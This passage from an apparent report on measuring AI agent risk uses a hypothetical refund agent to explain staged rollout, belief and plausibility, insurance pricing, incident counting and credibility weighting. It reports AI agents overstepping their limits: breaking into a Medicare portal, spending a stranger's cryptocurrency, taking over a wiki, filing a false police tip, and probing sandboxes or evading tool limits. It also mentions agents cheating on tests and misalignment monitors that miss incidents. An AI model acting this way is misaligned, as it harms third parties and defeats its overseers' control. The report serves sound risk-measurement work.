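| Clerks approve every refund | 1,000 | None | $0 |
| First launch | 5,000 | 1 in 333 | $900 |
| Expansion | 30,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $900 |
| Wider use | 180,000 | 1 in 12,000 | $900 |

During the first stage, the retailer counts all wrongful refunds that the agent proposes, even though the clerks stop them. If one unauthorised payment occurs during the first launch, the bound after 6,000 conversations is about 1 in 1,265 instead of 1 in 2,000. The next stage then shrinks from 30,000 conversations to about 19,000, unless the retailer finds a reason to stop altogether.

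The $900 is an average, so it doesn't protect the retailer from a trick that spreads among customers in an afternoon. To guard against that, the retailer needs a cap on total refunds, for example $500 a day, after which clerks take over. The cap works even if every estimate of the rate is wrong.

Criminals may also ignore an agent that can pay only $60, so a clean record at that limit is weak evidence of what will happen at $2,000. A higher limit, like any other major change, should begin a new sequence of stages. *Response to Consultation*, by AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including a new model, new tools, higher payment authority and a different customer population. It recommends repeating only the affected tests if the company being assessed can show that the rest of the system is unchanged.

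### Belief and plausibility

Most of these methods use probabilities or rates. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability does not show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from ignorance.

Lohn's example is a die with six sides, of which you have seen three. One has a star and two are blank. You know of one star, so the evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have a star, and its Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

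An expert can describe the same situation with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third.

People can use the numbers to see what a disagreement is about. In a study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, while a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics had a lot of evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group had almost no evidence either way. He doesn't claim that the groups thought this, and the reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

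Combining the judgements of several experts is harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined figure depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent and on how the analyst handles conflict between the two judgements.

| The remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
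| Certainty that it won't happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that it won't happen | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so their evidence for one combines to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the other two rows, their agreement on a catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their contradiction has a weight of 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance.

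Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. The retailer's five experts all read the same dossier, so either rule would count that evidence several times. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. He acknowledges that the choice of method can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify something nobody knows.

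### Why the retailer should still state a probability

Suppose one of the experts considers an organised fraud that would cost $40,000 next year. She puts the evidence for it at 0.02, the evidence against it at 0.70 and her ignorance at 0.28. Belief is then 2% and Plausibility is 30%. If the retailer treats these as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, the expected loss is between $800 and $12,000. A safeguard that would prevent the fraud is clearly worth buying at $500 but not at $20,000.

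If the safeguard costs $5,000, the retailer can't decide from the range alone. Lohn turns the three numbers into a probability by dropping the one for ignorance and rescaling the other two, which gives 0.02/0.72 = 2.8% and an expected loss of about $1,100. Another common method splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which gives 16% and an expected loss of $6,400. The retailer would buy the safeguard only under the second method.

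It has to either use the safeguard or skip it. If it cares only about average losses, skipping the safeguard means assuming that the probability is below 5,000/40,000, or 12.5%. Stating this assumption openly lets the fraud specialists object before the decision. They don't need a precise estimate to judge whether the probability is above or below 12.5%.

The retailer can also correct probabilities by an established method, scoring them against outcomes and updating them with data. Probabilities can express ignorance too, through a weak prior. Lohn himself wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Using his questions alongside probabilities seems the best use of his proposal. When the retailer knows little about a risk, it should usually pay for tests before it pays for safeguards.

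### How an insurer prices a risk without claims

Insurers need a number because they have to set a premium. Without a claims history, an underwriter starts with scenarios. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Li imagines an agent that leaks its login details and another that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. The first would fall under cyber insurance and the second under professional liability. The underwriter estimates the frequency and cost of each scenario, then adds amounts for uncertainty, expenses and profit.

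One scenario for the refund agent is ordinary unauthorised payments. After 30,000 clean conversations, the specialists' prior gave an average rate of 1 in 35,000. At 1.2 million conversations a year, that is about 34 payments. If each costs $500 including the investigation, the expected loss is $17,100 a year.

Another scenario is an organised attack that takes $400,000 in a weekend. The experts give it a 2% chance per year, so the expected loss is $8,000 a year. The insurer caps its payment for such an attack at $100,000, which reduces its own expected loss to $2,000 a year.

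Insurers often base the uncertainty charge on the standard deviation, a measure of how far the yearly loss typically falls from its average. The standard deviation of the number of ordinary payments is about 35, because the prior is so weak that the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher. If the rate were known to be exactly 1 in 35,000, it would be about 6. In dollars, the standard deviation is $17,400 for ordinary payments. For the attack, it is $14,000 with the limit and $56,000 without it. If the scenarios are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(17,400² + 14,000²) ≈ $22,300 with the limit and √(17,400² + 56,000²) ≈ $58,600 without it. The insurer in this example sets the uncertainty charge at 30% of the standard deviation and needs 30% of the premium for expenses and profit.

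| Part of the premium | With the $100,000 limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, ordinary payments | $17,100 | $17,100 |
| Expected loss, organised attack | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Uncertainty charge | $6,700 | $17,600 |
| Expenses and profit | $11,100 | $18,300 |
| Yearly premium | $36,900 | $61,000 |

The limit saves the retailer about $24,000 a year, but leaves it to pay $300,000 of the losses from a major attack. A deductible would save more. If the retailer paid the first $25,000 of ordinary losses each year, the insurer's expected loss on those would fall by about three quarters. Insurers also exclude losses they can't estimate, such as those that occur after the retailer removes the spending limit.

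The premium is only as reliable as the prior. With the same expected rate, the expected loss from ordinary payments would be $75,000 if the experts' opinion had ten times the weight, and about $2,000 if it had a tenth. No uncertainty charge based on one of these priors would cover the difference between the two losses, so an underwriter should calculate the premium under several priors.

Selling more policies makes an insurer's total claims more predictable only if the losses are independent. Suppose 100 retailers use the same agent, and each has a 2% chance per year of a $100,000 claim for an attack. If attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about two claims a year and will hardly ever get ten. If one trick works on every copy of the agent, the insurer will get no claims in most years, but one year in fifty all 100 retailers will claim and it will owe $10 million. *Arising Out of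 AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the same problem in a factory, where one badly adjusted AI vision system could pass thousands of defective products and lead to thousands of identical claims.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lyons compares this with "silent cyber", in which ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard forms for American liability insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) describes three in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise out of generative AI. A lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state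 regulators for permission to use such exclusions.

These exclusions would matter little for the refund agent, since a wrongful refund is the retailer's own financial loss and injures nobody. Cyber insurance is more relevant, and most cyber insurers were clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE said it treated AI as a "risk amplifier" and would still cover conventional cyber incidents that AI caused. But cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. When a customer talks the agent into a refund, the agent is using access the retailer gave it, and some insurers may not count that as a cyber loss. Some in the industry were also discussing excluding failures of a single AI model that affect many companies at once.

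Other firms sell cover specifically for AI. According to Claims Journal, Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover problems such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (October 2026) reported that the start-up Harbor had raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk.

AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with certification. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls. AIUC's consultation response lists those for an agent that might make an unauthorised refund: restrictions on payment tools, transaction limits, records of every tool call and, optionally, human approval. An independent tester then tries to make the agent break the rules.

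ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Even if an agent resisted every one of 5,000 independent attacks, an underwriter could only conclude from the rule of three that fewer than about 1 in 1,700 such attacks succeed. To turn that into a yearly loss, the underwriter would still have to estimate how many attacks real customers make and how closely those attacks resemble the simulated ones.

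The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The applicant decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. That does give AIUC an incentive to be strict, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, and if losses are rare, it may take years to have any effect.

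A retailer shopping for cover should therefore ask the insurer whether the policy would pay if a customer persuaded the agent to make a refund it has permission to make, without anyone breaking into a system. If the insurer won't confirm this in writing, the retailer should budget for the loss itself.

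## Counting incidents so that they can correct the score

The retailer launches its refund agent with an AIVSS score of 7.4 and an insurance premium based largely on its experts' opinions. To correct either number, it needs to know how many unauthorised payments the agent made, in how many conversations, and what score the agent had at the time. An ordinary customer-service log rarely contains all three, so the retailer has to decide what to record before launch.

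### What to record

The retailer has already defined an incident as an unauthorised payment. It should also decide how to count doubtful cases before anyone looks at the log, because otherwise employees will find reasons to leave them out if they like the agent or count them if they distrust it. If a case is still unclear, a reviewer who doesn't know the agent's score should decide.

The definition of an incident also needs a unit. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, while OpenAI calls the whole episode the "wiki incident". The episode could count as one incident or roughly 17,000, depending on the unit. The retailer measures exposure in conversations, so it should count conversations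 with at least one unauthorised payment. It should also mark cases that share a cause, because forty customers copying one trick in an afternoon would produce forty incidents but reveal only one weakness.

Near misses belong in a separate column from incidents that caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents. That definition makes sense for learning how things go wrong, but using it to correct a score would be a mistake, because two unauthorised payments and 40 blocked attempts would count as 42 incidents.

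Alerts also need their own column. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Suppose the agent makes 10 unauthorised payments in 100,000 conversations, and a monitor catches half of them but also flags one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. It would raise about 105 flags, about 100 of them false. If the retailer counted flags as incidents, its incident rate would be about ten times too high.

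A record of one case could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type | Incident: unauthorised payment of $55 |
| Happened | 3 March |
| Discovered | 21 April, in the monthly audit |
| Agent version | 2.1 |
| Controls in force | $60 limit per refund, $500 daily cap |
| Score beforehand | 7.4 on AIVSS 0.8, rated on 10 January, with all ten factor ratings |
| Cause | Forged receipt, same as case 11 |

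The score has to be the one from before the incident. Someone rating an agent just after it has paid out $40,000 will probably rate it as more autonomous than they would have a week earlier. If the retailer keeps the ten ratings as well as the total, it can recalculate old scores when OWASP changes the formula, without rating the agents again.

A second table records exposure, which is the number of conversations in which each agent had the power to make payments, for each week, version and set of controls. This table must include agents that never had an incident. Suppose eight of the ten agents that made unauthorised payments had scored "high". If 80% of all the retailer's agents score "high", the score did not help the retailer identify which agents were more likely to make unauthorised payments.

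### What the public databases count

Public collections of AI incidents mostly lack the second table, and their entries vary in what they describe. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers breaches at several companies in a single entry. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes a reorganisation. According to the entry's AI-written explanation, it was included because the reorganisation could make future incidents more likely. Adding these entries together would not give a meaningful count of incidents, though both may be useful to readers who follow AI news.

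Counts also depend on which companies publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from tests by METR, which evaluates AI models. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those it considered most interesting. Companies shared two more cases anonymously. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This difference more likely reflects how many cases Anthropic describes in detail than how dangerous its agents are. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

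Trends have the same problem. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a count of 698 incidents from public transcripts and a fivefold rise in six months. If people used agents five times as much over those months, or became five times as likely to post a transcript when something went wrong, the incident rate per run might not have changed.

### Who has to report, and when

The AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents in Europe, but as The Next Web points out, such duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that never searches its logs therefore doesn't have to report the incidents it would have found there.

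*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a voluntary procedure for disclosing safety incidents that OpenAI announced in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI then promises to publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, such as those that involve other organisations, can take longer. These deadlines shorten the time between review and publication, but most of the delay so far has come before anyone noticed the incident.

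The bigger obstacle to estimating a rate is that companies choose which incidents to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not disclose the wiki case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Omitting similar cases takes little away from a list of ways in which agents can fail, but it removes most of the data needed to estimate a rate.

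### Three disclosures from 2026

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Forlini dates the earliest case to January, whereas Fried and Sabin had dated one to October. They may be dating the same case differently, because one case covers file uploads in both October and January. Another case covers 27 summaries in which a model had written itself instructions to ignore its developers.

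The figure of 19 is therefore a count of write-ups. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in September. The 19 cases can show what agents can do, but a rate based on them would be meaningless.

An OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's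 announcement on 24 September, so a database that used press coverage to date the breach would place it three months too late.

The numerator here is one run. The same agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute, which would count as a near miss. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs, but many of those runs probably had no route to a government website, so using them all as the denominator would make the rate look too low. A more useful denominator is the number of runs in which an agent had live internet access or, ideally, the number in which it also met a restriction it could have broken.

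Anthropic's October report on unintended actions sorts its examples by behaviour. Claude submitted forms, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used URL shorteners to escape the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. How many count as incidents depends on the definition. For example, Claude broke a rule by using URL shorteners but didn't obviously harm anyone.

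A false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This was an incident if the définition covers any unauthorised action on somebody else's system, but only a near miss if it requires harm. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), the police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, although it had been in their website's records all along.

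The obvious denominator is the number of runs in which Claude could act on live websites. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier scan of 481 million transcripts, whose first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Dividing by all 481 million instead of the 9.2 million would make any incident rate look about 52 times lower.

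| Case | Happened | Developer knew | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI model spends from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | 67 to 96 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 accesses outside systems | January | August | Six to eight months |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a more usable count. It gave models a hacking exercise with open internet access and, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains, some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. This gives a rate of 21%, but only for that exercise under those permissive conditions.

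### Incidents that nobody found

If the retailer's checks catch half of all unauthorised payments and find three, the true number is about 3/0.5 = 6. This estimate is rough, and a true number anywhere from 3 to 12 would be unsurprising.

The retailer can measure the detection rate by planting wrongful refunds in the files and seeing how many its auditors find. If they find 10 out of 20, the detection rate is between 27% and 73%, so three recorded incidents imply between 4 and 11 actual incidents. The range is wider still after allowing for chance in which actual incidents the auditors caught.

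Comparing two independent ways of finding incidents also gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the monthly audit finds 12 unauthorised payments, the fraud desk finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The audit caught half of the fraud desk's cases, so it presumably caught about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 24. The two lists contain 16 different cases, so about 8 are missing. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to catch the same obvious cases, and it can't include a kind of fraud that neither would recognise.

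OpenAI's monitoring shows how such a comparison can mislead. According to AiNews, a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents caught every incident that staff had reported, and others. The calculation above would therefore put the number of missed incidents at zero. But staff probably report the conspicuous cases, and the result applies only to the runs that the monitor covered. After the June incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic.

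Coverage was also the weak point in Anthropic's first search. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the roughly 141,000 transcripts to check, but this left out a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident. If a search covers 80% of the relevant runs and catches 60% of the incidents in them, it detects only 48% of all incidents. Anthropic's wider scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty.

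The clearest warning sign is when outsiders find cases that are missing from the company's own log. After the wiki case, Fortune (2026) reported that the same independent researchers had found several more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

Counts of recent incidents need a further correction because some incidents haven't been found yet. Insurers make a similar correction when they estimate claims that are "incurred but not reported". If the retailer usually finds 40% of unauthorised payments within a month, and it has found two from last month, it should expect a total of about five. This works only if the retailer searches equally hard all the time. OpenAI found many of its cases in a retrospective review, so the delays in finding them mainly reflect when it started looking. For the same reason, the small number of cases from after June doesn't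 show that its agents improved.

Uneven auditing can also make a bad score look accurate. Suppose two agents each make 10 unauthorised payments in 100,000 conversations, but the retailer audits the one with the higher score more closely. It finds 8 of that agent's payments and 2 of the other's, so the score seems to have picked out an agent four times as dangerous. To avoid this, the retailer should audit the same share of every agent's conversations, chosen at random. Extra audits of high-scoring agents can still catch unauthorised payments, but the retailer should leave their results out when it tests the score.

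### When a warning prevents the harm

Tests of medical scores face a different problem, the treatment paradox. If a score indicates that a patient is likely to get worse, doctors treat the patient. The patient then recovers, so the score looks like a false alarm in the data.

Suppose that, without human review, the retailer's high-scoring agents would make 10 unauthorised payments per 100,000 conversations and its low-scoring agents would make one. The retailer trusts the score, so it has clerks approve every refund by the high-scoring agents, which prevents 95% of their unauthorised payments. The high-scoring agents now make 0.5 per 100,000, half as many as the low-scoring agents, so the score seems to rank agents backwards.

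A low score can cause the opposite error. If the retailer gives low-scoring agents higher spending limits because they seem safe, those agents may have more incidents than they would have had under the old limits.

To notice the paradox, the company has to know which controls each agent had and when, and compare agents with similar scores but different controls. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because a manager chose which agents to restrict, perhaps for reasons the form doesn't include.

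When clerks approve refunds, the retailer can make a better correction by continuing to count the wrongful refunds that agents propose, as it does in the first stage of a launch. These proposals show roughly what the agents would have paid without the clerks. In this example, the high-scoring agents would still propose 10 per 100,000, and the score would look right. The retailer could instead skip approval in a random 10% of conversations, with refunds limited to $60. But at 10 incidents per 100,000, it would expect only one incident among the 10,000 unapproved conversations in every 100,000, so it would learn slowly. Skipping approval would also be irresponsible if the possible harms were much worse than a $60 refund.

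Some controls prevent the incidents that would have been counted to check the score. If the retailer removes an agent's access to payments, it will never learn how often the agent would have misused that access. It can only score the agent again without payment access and compare the new score with the incidents that follow.

OpenAI said in a statement reported by Forlini that it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. The block should reduce the number of break-ins even if the models behave no better, while the extra monitoring should increase the share that OpenAI notices. Anyone comparing the counts from before and after these changes can't separate their effects from a change in the models unless OpenAI also publishes how many runs still had internet access and how many of those it checked.

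### Incidents from an old version

By the time a company has found and counted its incidents, it may have replaced the agent that caused them. In June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent a stranger's cryptocurrency. When Forlini reported the case in October, OpenAI's flagship was already GPT-6 Astra. The Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic caught in August was an early version from January.

A new version of a model can be worse than earlier ones. OpenAI describes a model built for long tasks that often kept looking for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

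Pooling results from different models can hide differences between them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, in 10 runs. Nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5, so the other six models together apparently had one such run in 79.

| Models | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate |
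|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| The other six | 1 of 79 | 1.3% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |

If all the models were equally prone to such actions, a split at least this lopsided against Mythos 5 would occur about one time in 3,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The pooled rate of 8.2% is far too low for Mythos 5 and far too high for the rest.

When incidents are rarer, the retailer often won't be able to tell whether a new version has a different incident rate. Suppose the old version had three unauthorised payments in 180,000 conversations and the new one has had none in 60,000. At the old rate, 60,000 conversations would produce one unauthorised payment on average, and the chance of none would be 37%.

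The retailer can learn more by replaying old incidents. Before redeploying the model that kept trying to get out, OpenAI built new tests from incidents it had seen in use, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The retailer could take the customers' messages from ten old incidents and run each 100 times on both versions. If the tricks work 40% of the time on the old version and 10% on the new one, its first estimate of the new version's incident rate could be a quarter of the old rate.

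That estimate is probably too low, because it covers only tricks that worked on the old version. The new version may have weaknesses that no customer has found yet. The replay is even less informative if the developer trained the new version on those ten conversations, so the retailer should withhold a few of them from the developer until after the test.

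## Combining the first incidents with the expert prior

The retailer's refund agent has now handled 60,000 conversations, with three unauthorised payments on record. The fraud specialists' prior was equivalent to having observed one incident in 5,000 conversations. The record alone gives a rate of 1 in 20,000, a quarter of the rate they expected.

The analyst adds the real incidents and runs to the imagined ones, as with a clean record. The only mathematical change is that three incidents multiply the gamma curve by an extra λ³, which adds three to the imagined incidents. The posterior mean is (1 + 3)/(5,000 + 60,000) = 4/65,000, or 1 in 16,250. Three incidents still leave a lot of doubt, with a 90% range from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 8,400.

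Updating in two steps gives the same result. After the first 30,000 runs, which had no incidents, the posterior was equivalent to one incident in 35,000 runs. Adding three incidents in the next 30,000 runs makes it equivalent to four in 65,000. At a constant rate, all three incidents would fall in the second half one time in eight, so their timing alone is little cause for alarm.

The posterior mean is also a weighted average of the record and the prior:

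(60,000/65,000) × 1/20,000 + (5,000/65,000) × 1/5,000 = 1/16,250

The record has 92% of the weight and the specialists have 8%. Actuaries call the record's share its credibility.

### Credibility and the constant k

In 1918, the American actuary Albert Whitney worked on a similar problem in workers' compensation insurance. A small employer with no accidents last year may be careful or lucky, so its premium should depend partly on its own record and partly on the record of its whole trade. Whitney's solution was a weighted average in which the weight on the employer's own record is

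Z = n/(n + k)

where n is the employer's exposure and k is a constant. In 1967, the Swiss mathematician Hans Bühlmann showed that this weight gives the smallest expected squared error of any weighted average of the two figures. His proof doesn't require a gamma distribution or any other particular curve.

The constant k is the amount of exposure at which the record and the prior get equal weight. It equals the variance of a single run's outcome, for an agent with a known rate, divided by the variance of the true rates between agents. The more agents' true rates differ, the less accurately the group average predicts any one agent's rate, so the smaller k is and the sooner the agent's own record outweighs the prior. For the specialists' prior, k is 5,000, the number of imagined runs.

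An insurer with several similar customers can estimate k from their records instead of asking experts. Suppose ten retailers use refund agents of the same kind, each with 60,000 conversations, and record these numbers of unauthorised payments:

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 13

The average is 4 and the variance is 16. If all ten agents had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a variance of about 4, so the remaining 12 presumably comes from real differences between them. For rare incidents, k is n × average/(variance − average), which is 60,000 × 4/12 = 20,000. Each retailer's own record gets a weight of 60,000/80,000, or 75%.

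| Recorded incidents | Rate from the record alone | Credibility estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 18,500 |
| 13 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 5,600 |

Ten agents are too few to estimate k reliably. Without the retailer that had 13 incidents, k would be 48,000 and the weight would drop to 56%. The method also assumes that all ten retailers look equally hard for incidents. If some hardly audit their refunds, their low counts will look like real differences in risk, and the insurer will put too much trust in each retailer's own record.

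An older actuarial rule gives a very different answer for the refund agent. Under this rule, a record gets full weight only once it contains 1,082 claims, enough to keep the effect of chance within 5% nine times out of ten. A smaller record's weight is the square root of its number of claims divided by 1,082. Three incidents would get √(3/1,082), or about 5%, so the estimate would barely move from 1 in 5,000. The rule accounts for noise in the record but not for the quality of the estimate it is combined with. That may be acceptable when that estimate comes from a large and stable class of employers, but here it comes from the opinions of five people.

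### An overconfident prior

Now suppose the specialists had given the same average of 1 in 5,000 but had been 90% sure that the rate was between 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 3,600. That range is as narrow as if they had seen 20 incidents in 100,000 runs. With the same record of 3 incidents in 60,000 runs, the posterior mean is (20 + 3)/(100,000 + 60,000) = 23/160,000, or about 1 in 7,000.

That is nearly three times the recorded rate. If the true rate were 1 in 7,000, the chance of three or fewer incidents in 60,000 runs would be about 3%. The posterior's 90% range, from 1 in 10,200 to 1 in 5,100, doesn't include the recorded 1 in 20,000. The retailer would need 1.2 million runs instead of 60,000 to give the record a weight of 92% again. At 1,000 runs a day, that would take more than three years instead of two months.

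In this example the mistake makes the retailer too cautious. It would be worse if the specialists were just as confident but underestimated the risk. Suppose they expected 1 incident in 100,000 runs and their ranges carried as much weight as a million runs. After three incidents, the estimate would be 13/1,060,000, or 1 in 81,500, and the retailer would believe that its agent was four times safer than the record shows.

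The retailer can check for this kind of conflict before it combines the prior with the incidents. The overconfident prior implied an average of 12 incidents in 60,000 runs and a 1% chance of three or fewer. The weaker prior had the same average but gave that outcome a 27% chance. A result that had a 1% chance suggests that the prior was wrong or that the auditors missed incidents, and the retailer should find out which.

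If the analyst asks the specialists for a new prior at that point, their estimate may already reflect the three incidents, which they have now seen. Updating that prior with the same incidents would then count them twice.

It's better to prepare for the conflict before launch by using a mixture of priors. The retailer could give the specialists' narrow prior a 50% chance of being right and the weak prior the other 50%. Each prior's share then changes according to the probability it gave to the number of incidents in the log. The weak prior gave exactly three incidents a probability of 6.1% and the narrow one gave 0.67%, so the weak prior's share rises from 50% to about 90%. The posterior mean is 1 in 14,300. If the log had contained 12 incidents instead, the narrow prior's share would have risen.

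The results of seed questions can also help set the weight of the expert prior. If an expert's ranges should be 2.4 times as wide, as with the expert who had five hits out of ten, the prior should count as roughly a sixth of the imagined experience, because the weight falls with the square of the width. The prior of 20 incidents in 100,000 runs would then become about 3.5 in 17,400, and the posterior mean would be about 1 in 12,000.

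### Incidents that the auditors missed

These estimates assume that the log is complete. If the retailer finds only half of the unauthorised payments, 60,000 runs count as only 30,000 fully observed runs. With the weak prior, the estimated rate is then (1 + 3)/(5,000 + 30,000) = 4/35,000, or 1 in 8,750.

Doubling the number of incidents instead, from three to six, would give 7/65,000, or 1 in 9,300. That is close, but it counts three unobserved incidents as data, so the range around the estimate would be too narrow. The detection rate is also uncertain. If it is between 27% and 73%, as in the test with 20 planted refunds, the posterior mean is between 1 in 5,300 and 1 in 12,200.

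The last column below uses the insurer's earlier assumptions of 1.2 million conversations a year and $500 per unauthorised payment.

| Prior | Incidents found | Weight on the record | Posterior mean | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 runs | All | 92% | 1 in 16,250 | $37,000 |
| 20 in 100,000 runs | All | 38% | 1 in 7,000 | $86,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 runs | Half | 86% | 1 in 8,750 | $69,000 |

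So a mistake about either the experts or the auditors can roughly double the insurer's estimate. More conversations will gradually correct an overconfident prior, but not a wrong detection rate. For a retailer with both problems, measuring the detection rate is probably the better use of money.

### Correcting a whole point scale

Three incidents can show whether the scale as a whole overpredicts or underpredicts incidents, but they are far too few to show whether a missing spending limit should score two points or three.

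Suppose the retailer's form assigns an incident rate to every score, and those rates imply a total of 12 incidents across all its agents over a period in which the auditors found three. If the retailer trusts the overall level of the scale as much as one incident's worth of experience, it should multiply every predicted rate by (1 + 3)/(1 + 12), or about 0.31. This lowers a predicted rate of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 6,500 and leaves the ranking of the agents unchanged.

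The retailer can't do this with AIVSS until it attaches a rate to each severity level.

### OWASP's 2026 Top 10

OWASP, the foundation behind AIVSS, also publishes the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which ranks the main security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs). Practitioners' votes alone determined the earlier rankings. For the new edition, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), the foundation had to decide how much weight to give its first incident data.

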